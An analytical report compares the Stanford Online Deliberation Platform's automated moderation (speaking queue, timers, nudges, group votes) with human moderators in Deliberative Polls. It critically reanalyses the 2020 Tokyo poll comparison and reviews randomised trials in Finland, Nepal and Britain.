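# Automated and Human Moderation Compared on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform

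## How the platform does a moderator's work

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform is browser-based video software for small groups discussing a question of public policy. Instead of a human moderator, it uses a speaking queue, timers, on-screen prompts and group votes to handle the procedural work. The two Stanford teams that built it, the Center for Deliberative Democracy and the Crowdsourced Democracy Team, call these features an "automated moderator" on Stanford's *Online Deliberation Platform* page. Small pilots began in 2018. By the end of 2025, more than 30,000 people had taken part in discussions on the platform, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026), a description of the design by three of its developers.

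The claim that the software can stand in for a trained moderator comes from a handbook chapter, *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (2023). Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues compared an online poll on solar energy, run on the platform in Japan in 2020, with earlier Japanese polls in which human moderators led groups in person. They concluded that the software performed "on par" with the in-person format, and they reported preliminary evidence that women and men took part more equally online. Participants were not randomly assigned to the software or a moderator. The polls took place years apart with different people, and they differed in medium as well as moderation, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of replacing the moderator. The people who built the software and the inventor of the polling method are among the chapter's authors.

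### What a moderator may and may not do

That method is Deliberative Polling, which James Fishkin, now a professor at Stanford, devised in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample of the public about an issue, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together, traditionally for a weekend. The participants discuss the issue in small groups and agree on questions, which experts with competing views answer at a plenary session. The participants then take the same survey again. Most people have little reason to study most policy questions, and the second survey is meant to estimate what the public would think if it had studied the issue. Stanford's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* reports over 150 uses in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions.

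Such a poll measures opinion shift, the change in survey answers from before to after, and a moderator with views of their own could easily push it one way. The rules for moderators are therefore strict. The *Online Deliberative Polling Facilitator’s Guide*, written for a project of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, sets them out for groups of 12. Moderators introduce themselves by name and reveal nothing else about themselves. They express no opinion, even by facial expression, and add no facts from outside the briefing materials. They do not seek consensus, and they allow a show of hands only to choose questions for the experts when the group cannot settle on them any other way.

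A moderator must not correct a participant's false statement, because that would mean joining the discussion. The moderator can instead ask what the others think, point to the page of the briefing materials that covers the matter, or suggest it as a question for the experts.

The moderator also keeps time, draws out quiet people, holds back talkative ones and makes sure both sides get a hearing, if necessary by asking "what do the people against it say?" Near the end, the moderator helps the group write its two questions. Even so, the guide's general advice is to intervene as little as possible.

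Much of a moderator's job is holding back, for example by not showing a reaction, and software does this without training. The developers had to build only the duties that require action.

They wanted to run many more groups at once. A traditional poll of 300 people in groups of 12 needs 25 moderators, which is expensive but feasible. Alice Siu, then associate director of the Center for Deliberative Democracy, told Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020) that the dream was hundreds of thousands of simultaneous groups, and that nobody can train that many neutral moderators to a common standard. Travel also limited the number of groups. The developer Sukolsak Sakshuwong said in the Brown Institute's *2020-21 Magic Grant Profile* that automating the set-up had raised capacity from two or three simultaneous groups to 50. The largest event so far, one of Meta's forums in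 December 2022, filled 890 rooms in 19 languages.

### A session from arrival to the experts

A room is one small discussion group. The developers consider 8 to 15 people the best size, though actual rooms tend towards the lower end. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) gives 5 to 12 as typical. The median was eight across the 1,368 English-language rooms used in *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues, 2024).

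Participants usually arrive through a common link. The software fills one room at a time, up to a target size, with people picked at random from those waiting. It opens a new room only when enough people are waiting to meet a minimum. Organisers therefore don't need to predict how many people will turn up, which they can rarely do. However, latecomers tend to land together in the last rooms, so the mix is fully random only among people who are on time.

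Once an administrator starts the room, participants watch instructions and introduce themselves, which also lets them practise using the buttons. The software then plays a recorded prompt introducing the first agenda item, usually a policy proposal. The main arguments for and against stay on the screen while the group talks. Much of the moderating happens before the discussion, when organisers vet these arguments.

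The platform keeps every microphone off by default. A participant clicks "Request to Speak" and, if nobody else has the floor, gets 45 seconds to talk, with an enlarged picture and a countdown. Anyone who clicks during that time joins a queue that the whole room can see. A speaker who wants to continue goes to the back of the queue. Early on, the developers tried a weighted queue, which divided turns slightly more equally, but they preferred the plain version because people could see how it worked.

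In a room of ten where everybody wants to talk, the plain queue makes a speaker wait through nine turns, or six minutes and 45 seconds, before speaking again. A human moderator can let someone answer a direct challenge at once. The software instead offers "Interrupt Speaker", which opens a second microphone for 15 seconds and pauses the first speaker's clock. The interrupter must then wait 15 seconds before interrupting again. In practice, people use it to report a bad connection or ask for a quick clarification, so it does little to support a real back-and-forth.

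A **speaking nudge** is an on-screen prompt that points to the "Request to Speak" button. If nobody has spoken for 20 seconds, the platform sends one to everyone in the room. It also sends one privately to any participant who has been silent for a set period, typically 180 seconds, and an administrator can send one by hand. Some nudges address the person by name and invite a comment, while others quote the listed argument the group has discussed least. The software skips a random share of nudges so that the developers can measure their effect, and Gelauff and colleagues (2024) found that nudges lead people to join the speaking queue.

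The guide for human moderators tells them not to be afraid of silence, because someone will eventually talk. The software's twenty-second wait is short by that standard. But its nudge appears only on the quiet person's screen, while a human moderator has to single that person out in front of the group.

Any participant who thinks the group has exhausted an item can click "Move On", which starts a private vote. The proposal passes if more than 50% of the responses favour it and at least two people vote for it. Because only responses count, a proposal could pass by two votes to one in a room of twelve if the other nine people ignored the question. After a successful vote, the software closes the queue to new requests, lets the people already waiting have their turns, and then starts the next item.

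Clocks back up the votes, since every room has to finish on time for the plenary session. The organiser gives each item a duration, and at the start of each item the software works out afresh how much time it gets:

*time for the item = time left for discussion × the item's assigned duration ÷ the sum of the durations still to come*

The sum includes the item that is about to start. At 90% and again at 100% of the allotted time, participants see a prompt asking whether they have covered all the arguments. At 120%, the software moves the room to the next item regardless. The last item ends at 100%.

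In a one-hour session, the questions for the experts take 15 minutes and the recorded instructions about five, which leaves 40 minutes for discussion. If three items have durations in the ratio 2:1:1, the first gets 40 × 2 ÷ 4 = 20 minutes. The prompts come at 18 and 20 minutes, and the software moves the group on at 24. The remaining 16 minutes are split into 8 and 8. If the group overruns again, the second item ends after 9 minutes 36 seconds, and the third gets 6 minutes 24 seconds instead of the planned ten. The time the queue takes to empty would reduce this slightly further. If the group instead votes to leave the first item after 12 minutes, 28 minutes remain and each of the other items gets 14. Overruns therefore shorten the items at the end of the agenda, and an organiser who cares most about one item would do well to put it first.

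In the last 15 minutes, each participant can submit one question for the experts. Everybody ranks the submissions, and the software combines the rankings with a Borda score, which gives a question more points the higher each person ranks it and adds up the points. The group then discusses the questions in order of score. Others can suggest improvements, but only the author can edit the text. Finally, the participants rank the questions twice more, first to choose one for the plenary session and then to choose a second. Because they already know the first choice when they rank for the second, they are less likely to choose two near-identical questions.

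The healthcare guide says that the best questions usually come out of disagreement, and it encourages moderators to point out when a disagreement might make a good question for the panel. On the platform, a participant has to notice this instead, but anyone can propose a question without first getting a turn to speak.

### Abuse, and the people behind the screen

The software transcribes speech as it happens, checks the transcript against a list of words for each language, and calculates a toxicity score, an estimate of how offensive a remark is. Participants can also report one another for abuse, for straying off topic or for technical trouble. The others in the room vote on whether there is a problem when the software flags possible abuse or a participant reports abuse or off-topic talk, but not when the report is technical. The result of the vote goes to a human supervisor.

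Supervisors watch many rooms on a monitoring page that shows how many people are in each room, which phase it has reached and how long it has been since anyone spoke. They can listen in invisibly, read transcripts, message participants, silence them temporarily or block them permanently. They can also force the result of a vote on whether to move on. "Self-moderating" therefore describes most discussions fairly, but it slightly overstates how much the whole system runs without human moderators. It is uncertain how well the safeguards would handle a hostile room. Gelauff and colleagues (2023) conceded that their deployments had produced few examples of hostile behaviour and called for experiments to stress-test this part of the design.

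### Where AI comes in

Participants encounter very little of what is now called AI. The voice that opens each item is a recording, and the queue, clocks and votes follow fixed rules, although Stanford HAI's headline used the word "chatbot". Machine learning works mostly in the background, where it produces the live transcripts and estimates how toxic and how relevant each contribution is. It also tracks which listed arguments the group has discussed, so that the platform can nudge the group by quoting a neglected one. These nudges are the software's closest equivalent to a moderator asking what the other side would say, but they can only repeat text that organisers approved in advance. Outside the rooms, AI can help draft an agenda for experts to vet and condense the questions from all the rooms into a short list for the panel.

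The designers keep AI out of the substance of the discussion. They don't use it to summarise, rephrase or fact-check what people have said, or to take a position. Most AI-based interventions in a live room need a human decision first.

Gelauff and colleagues (2023) left it to participants and supervisors to identify abuse and off-topic talk because they judged that the algorithms of the day were not robust enough to detect them in all cases. Gelauff and colleagues (2026) accept that large language models can now steer a conversation, but choose not to use them that way because they want the group to run its own discussion rather than defer to a moderator persona.

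A human moderator does some things that the software does not. Gelauff and colleagues (2023) named the most important difference, which is that a person can tell from faces and the course of the conversation when to bring somebody in or when a topic is exhausted, while the software has only timers and votes. Ashish Goel, who led the engineering side, made a similar point to Stanford HAI, adding that a moderator knows which topics are sensitive and can sense undercurrents in the room. A moderator may also respond to false statements, though only mildly. On the platform, an untrue claim stands unless another participant challenges it or somebody turns it into a question for the experts.

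### The software of 2020 and the software of 2026

The Japanese poll took place in April 2020, and the platform has changed considerably since. It already had 45-second turns, 15-second interruptions and a three-minute threshold for individual nudges as defaults. Other parts were added later, according to the change log in the 2026 chapter.

| Feature | April 2020 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Room assignment | Organisers send people to rooms | Usually random, on arrival (since March 2021) |
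| Wording of nudges | Always the same text | Random choice from up to 20 texts (since March 2021) |
| Nudges that quote a neglected argument | None | Yes (since May 2022) |
| Forced move at 120% of an item's time | New that month | Yes |
| Toxicity scoring | Perspective API, an outside tool from Google and Jigsaw | The platform's own service (since May 2026) |
| After a vote against a speaker | Possible temporary mute | Supervisor decides |
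| AI help in combining rooms' questions | None | Optional (since April 2025) |

The log gives months but not days, so it is unclear whether the Japanese rooms ran under the 120% rule. They did run on the simpler version of the platform, which could not yet detect which arguments a group had neglected, so its only help with balance was to list the arguments on the screen.

According to the log, a software fault kept participants from seeing speaking nudges from February 2025 to February 2026, although the software recorded the nudges as shown. Groups that met during that time had the queue, the clocks and the votes, but no automatic prompt to bring in a silent member.

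## The 2020 Japanese poll and its in-person benchmarks

Over one weekend in April 2020, 156 residents of Tokyo met online to discuss the future of solar power. According to Stanford's *Tokyo-city wide online Deliberative Poll*, Hong Kong Baptist University (HKBU) led the project with Kyoto University and a Texas college, and used the Stanford software to run the small groups. The project was academic research, and HKBU planned three online Deliberative Polls as part of a wider study of how Asian countries involve citizens in energy policy.

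The organisers picked adults at random from those willing to take part, paid them, and matched the group to Tokyo's population by age and sex. Gelauff and colleagues report very little drop-out. Participants were then randomly assigned to 15 groups of 8 to 12. Every group used the software, so the random assignment determined only who talked to whom.

After a 20-minute equipment test, each group talked for an hour and sent two questions to a panel of experts, who answered on Zoom for another hour. The groups then repeated this with a second agenda. They met a third time for a 45-minute debrief, and everybody filled in the final survey straight afterwards.

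The 15 groups each met three times, for a total of 45 sessions, but the analysis of the discussions uses only 27. It excludes all 15 debriefs, which were shorter and had a different purpose, and three first-round sessions with serious technical trouble. Excluding the debriefs seems reasonable, but excluding the three faulty sessions is harder to justify, because they were a fifth of the first round and an in-person group doesn't lose its session to a bad connection. The speaking data therefore describe only sessions in which the software worked. The ratings are less affected, since participants gave them once, for the whole event.

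### The two polls with human moderators

The more important benchmark was a Deliberative Poll held in Tokyo in August 2012, seventeen months after the Fukushima nuclear accident. The government wanted to know whether nuclear power should provide 0%, 15%, or 20–25% of Japan's electricity in 2030. Sone (2014), in *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll*, quotes Fishkin as calling the poll the first of its kind that any government had commissioned before a national decision.

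The organisers recruited the 285 participants from all over Japan through a telephone survey with 6,849 respondents, according to the poll's official report, *エネルギー・環境の選択肢に関する討論型世論調査 調査報告書* (2012), by its executive committee. Gelauff and colleagues describe the participants as a representative sample in Tokyo, but Tokyo was just the venue. Only 94 of them were women. The participants met in 20 groups of about 15 for two 90-minute discussions, each followed by a plenary session.

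The committee chose moderators who had moderated earlier Deliberative Polls or run group interviews, and gave them a briefing and a full day of training that included three practice discussions. Fishkin and Siu, who later co-wrote the 2023 chapter, taught part of the training.

The second benchmark is a 2014 poll of 204 people in Sapporo. Stanford's *Deliberative Polling® on Snow and Snow Removal in Sapporo, Japan* describes it as a joint project with Keio University on how the city should clear its snow. The Sapporo and online polls share a country, language and method but differ in city and topic.

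### How participants rated the discussions

All three polls ended with a survey asking participants to rate statements about the event. For each statement, Gelauff and colleagues calculated a net positive score, which is the percentage who gave a high rating (6 to 10) minus the percentage who gave a low one (0 to 4). They added up these scores and got 339 for the online poll, 310 for the 2012 poll and 317 for the 2014 poll. These totals are the main numerical basis for the claim that the software performed on par with human moderators.

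The chapter describes its totals as covering seven questions, but its table contains six. The table's "High" and "Low" column headings are also swapped. The 2012 report confirms this, because it gives 87.4% as the share who found the small groups useful, and the chapter lists that figure under "Low". The table below corrects the headings, and its scores and sums were calculated for this report from the chapter's percentages.

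| Statement, shortened | In person, 2012 | In person, 2014 | Online, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small groups helped me clarify my positions | 84.1 | 77.4 | 75.0 |
| Everyone had an opportunity to participate | 77.5 | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| Members participated relatively equally | 44.5 | 29.5 | 45.6 |
| The platform tried to make sure opposing arguments were considered | −14.7 | 24.0 | 38.5 |
| The group covered the important aspects | 52.9 | 46.5 | 43.0 |
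| I learned a lot about people very different from me | 63.7 | 71.5 | 67.4 |
| **Sum of all six** | **308.0** | **311.5** | **336.8** |
| **Sum without opposing arguments** | **322.7** | **287.5** | **298.3** |

The six-question sums are slightly lower than the published ones. Excluding people who gave no opinion from the percentages produces the published sums exactly (310, 317 and 339), so "seven" should almost certainly be "six", with no question missing.

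The online poll's 29-point lead over the 2012 poll depends entirely on the question about opposing arguments. Without that question, the online poll trails the 2012 poll by 24 points but still leads the 2014 poll by 11.

The comparison is also weakest on that question. In 2012, participants rated a statement about whether the moderator had urged people to take opposing opinions into account, and the executive committee reported that 36.1% chose the lowest possible rating. But moderators had been trained to intervene as little as possible. If participants raised the opposing arguments on their own, a good moderator had no reason to urge anything, and an honest participant would have disagreed with the statement. The online participants rated whether "the discussion platform" had tried to get opposing arguments considered, with the main arguments for and against displayed on their screens.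 The score of −14.7 therefore doesn't show that the human-led groups heard fewer opposing arguments.

The chapter's table gives the online wording for all three polls, which hides this difference. In 2012, the statement about everyone having an opportunity to participate was also about the moderator. Without these two statements, the figures are 245 for 2012, 225 for 2014 and 231 for the online poll, so the software falls between the two in-person benchmarks.

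The rating scales also differed. The chapter describes a scale from 0 to 10, but the 2012 survey used a scale from 1 to 7 for five of the six statements. Sorting both sets of ratings into low, middle and high makes them roughly comparable, though people may use the middle of a seven-point scale somewhat differently from the middle of an eleven-point one.

The online poll scored nine or ten points lower than the 2012 poll on three statements: clarifying positions, the opportunity to participate and covering the important aspects. If each participant counts as an independent draw, all three gaps are smaller than two standard errors, so chance could plausibly explain any one of them. The ratings are too imprecise to show whether the online discussions were worse or equally good.

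The net scores hide a difference in low ratings. In the online poll, 85% of people gave the small groups a high rating for clarifying their positions, about the same as in 2012 (87%), but 10.2% gave a low rating, compared with 3.3% in 2012 and 5.4% in 2014. The online poll also had the most low ratings for covering the important aspects. The authors don't explain this, but they mention participants struggling with faulty equipment, which may be part of the reason.

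The authors also made a looser comparison between seven in-person polls in six countries and three online polls in Japan, Hong Kong and Canada. Most of the online scores fell within the in-person range. The authors offer this only as a sign that Japan was not an outlier, but it is weak evidence even for that. Some of the in-person polls had published only average ratings, so the authors rescaled these from 0–10 to −100 to 100 and treated the results as net positive scores. The two measures are different, because if everybody in a poll answered 7, the net positive score would be 100 but the rescaled average would be 40. Since ratings were generally favourable, the conversion probably lowered some in-person scores and made it easier for the online polls to fall within the range.

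### Who did the talking

The speaking data are stronger evidence than the ratings because they record what people did. In 2012, men spoke an average of 996 words each and women 689, a ratio of 1.45. If men and women tended to talk equally, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about once in a thousand times (p = 0.001). In the online poll, men spoke an average of 293 seconds each and women 302, a ratio of 0.97 (p = 0.802).

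The organisers ran a matching poll on solar energy in Hong Kong, which Stanford's *Hong Kong online Deliberative Poll* dates to a weekend in July 2020. Men averaged 487 seconds and women 426, a ratio of 1.14 (p = 0.121). Gelauff and colleagues had no in-person poll from Hong Kong for comparison.

A high p-value means only that the test didn't detect a difference, and there may still be one. The Japanese averages and p-value imply a rough 95% range for the true gap, from women speaking about 80 seconds more than men to men speaking about 60 seconds more. If men spoke 60 seconds more, the ratio of their speaking time to women's would be about 1.2. So the online poll very probably had a smaller gender gap than the 2012 poll, but men may still have had a moderate advantage. The same calculation for Hong Kong allows a ratio above 1.3.

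The different units probably don't matter much. For the 2012 gap to disappear when measured in seconds, men would have had to speak 45% faster than women. The sex ratio of the groups is a more serious problem. Two thirds of the people in the 2012 poll were men, so a typical group had about five women and nine or ten men, while the organisers of the online poll matched its sex ratio to Tokyo's. Women may speak less when men outnumber them two to one, whoever is moderating. The online groups were also smaller. The queue and the 45-second turns could easily have helped too, since they stop anyone from speaking for long, but the data can't separate their effect from those of sex ratio and group size.

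Human moderation doesn't always produce a gap like the one in 2012. The chapter cites two earlier studies that disagree. Gerber's *Equal partners in dialogue?* (2015) examined an in-person Deliberative Poll across the European Union and found that women, working-class participants and people from newer member states spoke substantially less than others. Siu's *Deliberation & the challenge of inequality* (2017) covered one in-person and four remote polls, none with automated moderation, and found no significant difference between more and less privileged participants. The online poll's equal averages would look normal beside the polls Siu studied, and they look like an improvement mainly because the 2012 poll was so unequal.

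Men and women spoke for equal amounts of time on average, but individuals varied widely. Participants in the Japanese sessions spoke for an average of 165 seconds, or between three and four full turns, with a standard deviation of 123 seconds. Someone one standard deviation above the average would have spoken for nearly five minutes, and someone one standard deviation below it for 42 seconds, which is less than a full turn.

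Older people spoke more, with a correlation of 0.28 between age and speaking time on a scale from −1 to 1 (p < 0.001). The correlation rose slightly, to 0.31, when Gelauff and colleagues adjusted for differences between groups. The 2012 poll had shown the same tendency, so the software did not remove it. The correlations with income (0.04) and education (0.03) were close to zero and not significant. The chapter's abstract highlights the good results for gender, income and education but omits the age result, which is reported plainly in the text.

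The measured gap also casts doubt on the ratings. Participants in 2012 and 2020 gave almost the same scores, 44.5 and 45.6, to the statement that members participated relatively equally, even though men spoke 45% more than women in one poll and slightly less than women in the other. People may have been thinking about individuals rather than men and women. Even so, a rating that barely changes between such different situations is a poor way to detect what a moderator contributes.

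### Other explanations for the result

Gelauff and colleagues call the Japanese comparison "apples-to-apples". They say a meaningful comparison requires the same population, topic and rating scale, and that the Japanese polls meet all three conditions. But the 2012 poll had a different population and rating scale from the 2020 poll, and its topic was only loosely the same. The Sapporo poll had a different population and topic.

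The topics also differed in difficulty. Nuclear power was bitterly divisive in 2012, and the executive committee kept the venue out of the public eye so that participants could talk undisturbed. Solar panels are a much less contentious subject. Human moderators therefore had the harder job, and the software rarely had to handle hostile participants. People in 2012 also knew that the cabinet was about to make a decision, though it is unclear whether that would raise or lower their ratings.

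A cleaner test than comparing two energy polls held eight years apart would keep everyone online and give some groups a human moderator and others the software. Without the human-moderated groups, good results could simply mean that Deliberative Polling still works over video. Some evidence for this predates the Stanford platform. Sakano (2016), in *Web会議システムを用いたオンラインDP(討議型世論調査)の社会実験*, described Japan's first online Deliberative Poll, in which 101 people discussed radioactive waste using a web-meeting system. They learned about as much as people usually do in person, at an estimated third to a fifth of the cost.

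The most surprising omission is that the chapter reports neither changes of opinion nor gains in knowledge for the online poll, although the organisers in Japan surveyed participants before and after. The 2012 figures were available for comparison. Among the 285 participants that year, the share who favoured the no-nuclear option over the others rose from 33% in the telephone survey to 47% at the end. The share who knew how much of its energy Japan imports rose from 28% on arrival to 43%. Different topics would have made it difficult to compare opinions directly, but the chapter could at least have reported whether the online participants learned anything. Its claim of parity covers satisfaction and speaking time but not opinion change, which the method is designed to produce.

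The software's developers also chose the benchmarks and measures used to evaluate it, and part of their funding came from the Brown Institute grant that supported the platform's development. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Fishkin and Siu also had a stake in the human-moderated polls. But the 2012 organisers appointed an outside committee to check that their poll was neutral, and the chapter mentions no equivalent for the online poll.

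The paper's answer to much of this is that real civic exercises are evidence "in their own right". In both polls, ordinary adults used ordinary equipment to discuss a real policy question, not to test software. A laboratory study with students would miss many of the problems that come up in such a setting. This is a good argument for the modest conclusion that the software can run a real Deliberative Poll from start to finish and leave most participants satisfied. It doesn't support the stronger claim about moderators, because it doesn't show what the same people would have done with a human moderator in the room.

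Gelauff and colleagues concede that their design did not let them trace the results to particular features of the platform. They hope it can be used on a large scale if later deployments confirm the findings. They also warn that online polls can exclude people with poor connections or old equipment, and that older people may need extra help to take part. When they wrote the paper, they were already running randomised trials of individual features, and researchers later carried out randomised trials in Finland and Nepal.

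## Randomised trials and records from inside the rooms

### The Finnish Citizens' Parliament

In November 2023, researchers in Finland held a single Deliberative Poll in which they randomly assigned participants to a human moderator or the software, a comparison the Japanese study lacked. The 671 participants in the event, called the Citizens' Parliament, discussed four citizens' initiatives, which are proposals that go to the Finnish parliament once 50,000 people have signed them. The initiatives called for cheaper fuel, an end to a tax on diesel vehicles, legal cannabis, and a trial of supervised rooms for drug users.

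Grönlund, Herne and colleagues invited 30,000 randomly chosen Finns to take part, as they report in *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista* (2024). Of the 2,333 who volunteered, the researchers selected participants to match the population on sex, age, education, language and electoral district. They randomly assigned 200 people to face-to-face groups in a Helsinki hotel, 234 to Zoom groups and 237 to the Stanford platform. Each participant attended for one weekend and received €200. Groups had about ten members in all three formats. The same human moderators worked at the hotel and on Zoom after four training sessions. They were told to intervene only when necessary, as is usual in Deliberative Polling.

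Researchers at two Finnish universities led the project team, which included Fishkin and Siu, so the trial depended less on the platform's own developers than the 2023 chapter did.

Comparing each pair of arms measures a different effect. The hotel and Zoom groups had the same moderators, so a difference between them shows the effect of going online. This includes losing the meals and coffee breaks of a weekend away. Gelauff and colleagues (2026) concede that people bond during these in ways that the developers haven't managed to reproduce online.

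The comparison between Zoom and the platform comes closest to showing the effect of removing the moderator, but the software differs too. People on the platform had to use its queue, timed turns and votes. If they were less happy, they may have missed the moderator or disliked the queue. A fourth arm, with human moderators working inside the Stanford software, would help separate these explanations. This looks feasible because organisers have been able to switch off the platform's management of speakers and agenda since 2019.

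Comparing deliberation in a hotel with deliberation on the platform can't show what caused a difference in results, because the two settings differ in many ways. The comparison is still useful because many organisers have to choose between them.

### What changed, and for whom

The Finnish researchers measured opinion shift and knowledge, the two outcomes missing from the Japanese chapter. On a scale from 0 to 10, average support for the supervised drug rooms rose from 5.5 to 6.2, and support for legal cannabis from 4.1 to 5.3. Support for cheaper fuel fell from 7.3 to 6.1, and support for ending the diesel tax from 6.1 to 4.9. On eight multiple-choice questions, the average share of correct answers rose from 30% to 56%.

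Those figures pool all 671 people. The main evidence comparing the arms is a conference abstract, Herne and Grönlund's *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode*. It reports that in all three arms, participants learned and opinions moved in the same direction and became less polarised. Herne and Grönlund found "slight differences" in how much people changed and concluded that the mode of deliberation did not affect the outcomes. Neither the abstract nor the technical report gives opinion or knowledge figures for each arm, so the size of those differences is hard to judge.

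There is also reason to expect similar shifts whatever the moderator does, because people in every arm received the same briefing booklet and could question experts. The share of correct answers rose by an average of 29 percentage points on the six questions that the booklet answered, and by 13 on the two that it didn't. This suggests that much of what people learned came from the booklet. If the booklet also accounted for much of the change in their opinions, the moderators had little left to influence. The trial can't show whether it did, because no arm received the booklet without holding a discussion.

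Satisfaction is the one outcome with published figures for each arm, and here the arms clearly differed (p < 0.001).

| Satisfaction with the event as a whole | Face to face | Zoom with human moderator | Stanford platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 200 | 234 | 237 |
| Very satisfied | 70% | 46% | 39% |
| Fairly satisfied | 25% | 47% | 45% |
| Very or fairly satisfied (published total) | 95% | 93% | 83% |

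Moving from in-person discussion to Zoom mainly lowered the share of people who were very satisfied, from 70% to 46%, even though the moderators were the same. The further drop to 39% on the platform is small enough to be due to chance. But the share who were less than fairly satisfied was 7% on Zoom and 17% on the platform. Allowing for some similarity within groups, the 95% range for that ten-point gap is roughly 3 to 17 points. Ratings of the Japanese online poll had a similar pattern.

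Grönlund and colleagues also report that participants rated nearly every survey item best face to face and worst on the platform, although ratings were very positive in every setting. They write in their Swedish summary that the setting affected how constructive and respectful the discussion was. But in the public announcement, *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, Lovio quotes Grönlund as saying that the setting did not seem to significantly affect opinions or participants' experience of the discussions. This fairly summarises the reported results on opinions, but not those on experience.

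The true gap in satisfaction could be larger. The platform's records list 266 people assigned to rooms at the Finnish event, 29 more than the 237 in the technical report. Some of the extra entries may be duplicates, because a participant who changes device or mistypes an email address can appear twice. Others may be people who gave up before the final survey. In the worst case, where all 29 were real people who left unhappy, satisfaction on the platform would be 74%. There is no comparable count for the hotel or Zoom. The participants were also younger than Finland as a whole, with 39% under 35 compared with 24% of the population, which may have made both online formats look better.

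### How large a difference the trial could have missed

*Good deliberation regardless of mode*, an earlier abstract by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues for the Finnish study, listed four hypotheses. Two predicted no difference between the three modes, one in opinion change and the other in knowledge.

An ordinary significance test is a poor way to confirm a prediction that two formats are equal. Small or noisy studies often miss real differences, so recruiting too few people can produce the predicted result even if the formats differ.

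It is more useful to ask how large a difference the study could have missed. For two arms of equal size, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their average shifts is approximately:

*margin = 1.96 × s × √(2 ÷ n) × √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of individual shifts, *n* is the number of people in each arm, *m* is the size of a discussion group, and *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, which measures how much members of the same group resemble each other. We need *ρ* because ten people who have spent a weekend talking to one another don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

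A hypothetical trial close in size to the Finnish one might have 220 people per arm and a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If group members don't resemble each other at all, the 95% margin of error for the difference between arms is about ±0.06. With groups of ten and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, it grows to about ±0.07.

On the 0–10 scale used in Finland, ±0.07 is ±0.7 points, which is as large as the average shift on supervised drug rooms. So even if two arms had both shown shifts of 0.7, one format could have moved people by 0.35 points and the other by 1.05, three times as much. The real margins could well be narrower, particularly if the researchers adjusted for people's earlier answers, but readers can't tell without the figures for each arm.

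To show that two formats are equivalent, researchers first decide the largest difference that would be too small to matter. They then check whether the whole range of plausible differences fits inside that limit. Suppose they chose 0.05, or half a point on the Finnish scale. With a margin of error of ±0.07, the trial couldn't show equivalence even if the observed difference were zero. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many people, or almost 900 per arm.

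By Herne and Grönlund's account, opinions moved in the same direction in all three formats. This finding is more modest but still useful, because Parliament mostly wanted to know whether informed citizens would become more or less favourable to each initiative. Herne also told Lovio that automated moderation is considerably cheaper. An organiser who cares mainly about the direction of opinion could reasonably accept somewhat less happy participants in exchange for a larger sample.

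### Trials in Nepal and Britain

A second randomised trial, held in Nepal in May 2025, compared online with offline deliberation on agricultural policy. Reul and colleagues describe it in *Nepalis Deliberate* (2026). One of them, Lodewijk Gelauff, is also a developer of the platform. The online groups used an audio-only version of the Stanford software and a different procedure for the final part of the session. The platform's records show 268 people assigned to 40 rooms, with 90 minutes scheduled for each person.

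Gelauff and colleagues (2026) report in one sentence that the Finnish findings "mostly hold" where the technology is less reliable, without listing the exceptions or giving figures. The offline groups and those using this version of the software differed in both medium and moderation, as did the hotel and platform groups in Finland.

The Nepali rooms also met during the twelve months when a fault hid speaking nudges from participants. The result, if it holds, therefore applies to a stripped-down system in which people heard one another but saw no faces and received no automatic invitations to speak. Similar opinion shifts under those conditions would be more impressive, and would suggest that the nudges do not produce the shifts.

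Nesta's *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* describes a British experiment that compared online with in-person deliberation. Between July and November 2025, the research foundation held 36 workshops on AI in public services, half online and half in person, and randomly assigned 280 people to them. Human facilitators led every workshop, so the experiment did not test the effect of removing the moderator.

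Nesta detected no difference between the formats in the quality of the discussion, how effective participants thought the process was, or how far their attitudes moved. Quality ratings averaged 4.76 out of 5, which left little room for either format to score higher. Participants enjoyed the in-person workshops more (9.26 against 8.75 out of 10, p = 0.007). This fits the Finnish result that people are somewhat less enthusiastic online, even with a human moderator.

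Nesta's team acknowledge that their data don't prove the two formats identical. But they argue that because the experiment could detect a half-point gap in enjoyment, any difference it missed elsewhere is probably smaller. A smaller difference could still matter, because attitudes moved by an average of only 0.39 points on a scale from 1 to 5. A missed difference of 0.3 points would amount to most of that change.

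### How much a nudge achieves

A trial of the whole platform can't show which parts of it work, but the developers can test the speaking nudges separately because the software randomly skips some of them. Gelauff and colleagues (2024) used records from 1,368 English-language rooms to compare what happened after 27,899 nudges to individuals with what happened after 5,222 skipped ones.

People asked to speak within 30 seconds of about 10.5% of the nudges and 6.4% of the skipped ones. Requests were 65% more likely after a nudge, and because nudges were skipped at random, this is good evidence that the nudges caused the increase.

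The effect is modest in absolute terms, at about four percentage points, or one extra request for every 24 nudges. That comes to roughly 1,150 extra requests across the whole dataset, less than one per room. The first nudge to a person worked best, with a response rate of around 15%. By the fourth, people responded no more often than after a skipped nudge. A 30-second window can't show whether a nudge produced an additional contribution or only brought forward one the person would have made a minute later.

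The study has no matching figure for human moderators, but a moderator who asks a quiet person for their view presumably gets an answer far more often than one time in ten. The nudge is more like a gentle reminder than a substitute for that question. If the platform's rooms are fairly equal, the queue and the short turns are probably the main reasons.

### Scoring what people say

To check whether the extra talk was worth hearing, Gelauff and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, rate contributions from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether the speaker supported the point with examples or anecdotes, introduced something new, built on what others had said, and raised points likely to improve the discussion that followed.

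The researchers tested the model against eight research assistants on 30 statements from a 2021 event, half by men and half by women. The assistants often disagreed, scoring between 0.45 and 0.61 on an index where 1 means perfect agreement. Because there was no correct answer, the researchers compared whose rating came closer to the average of the remaining assistants. The model came closer than single assistants on all four criteria and closer than pairs on three, but groups of three came closer than the model on all four.

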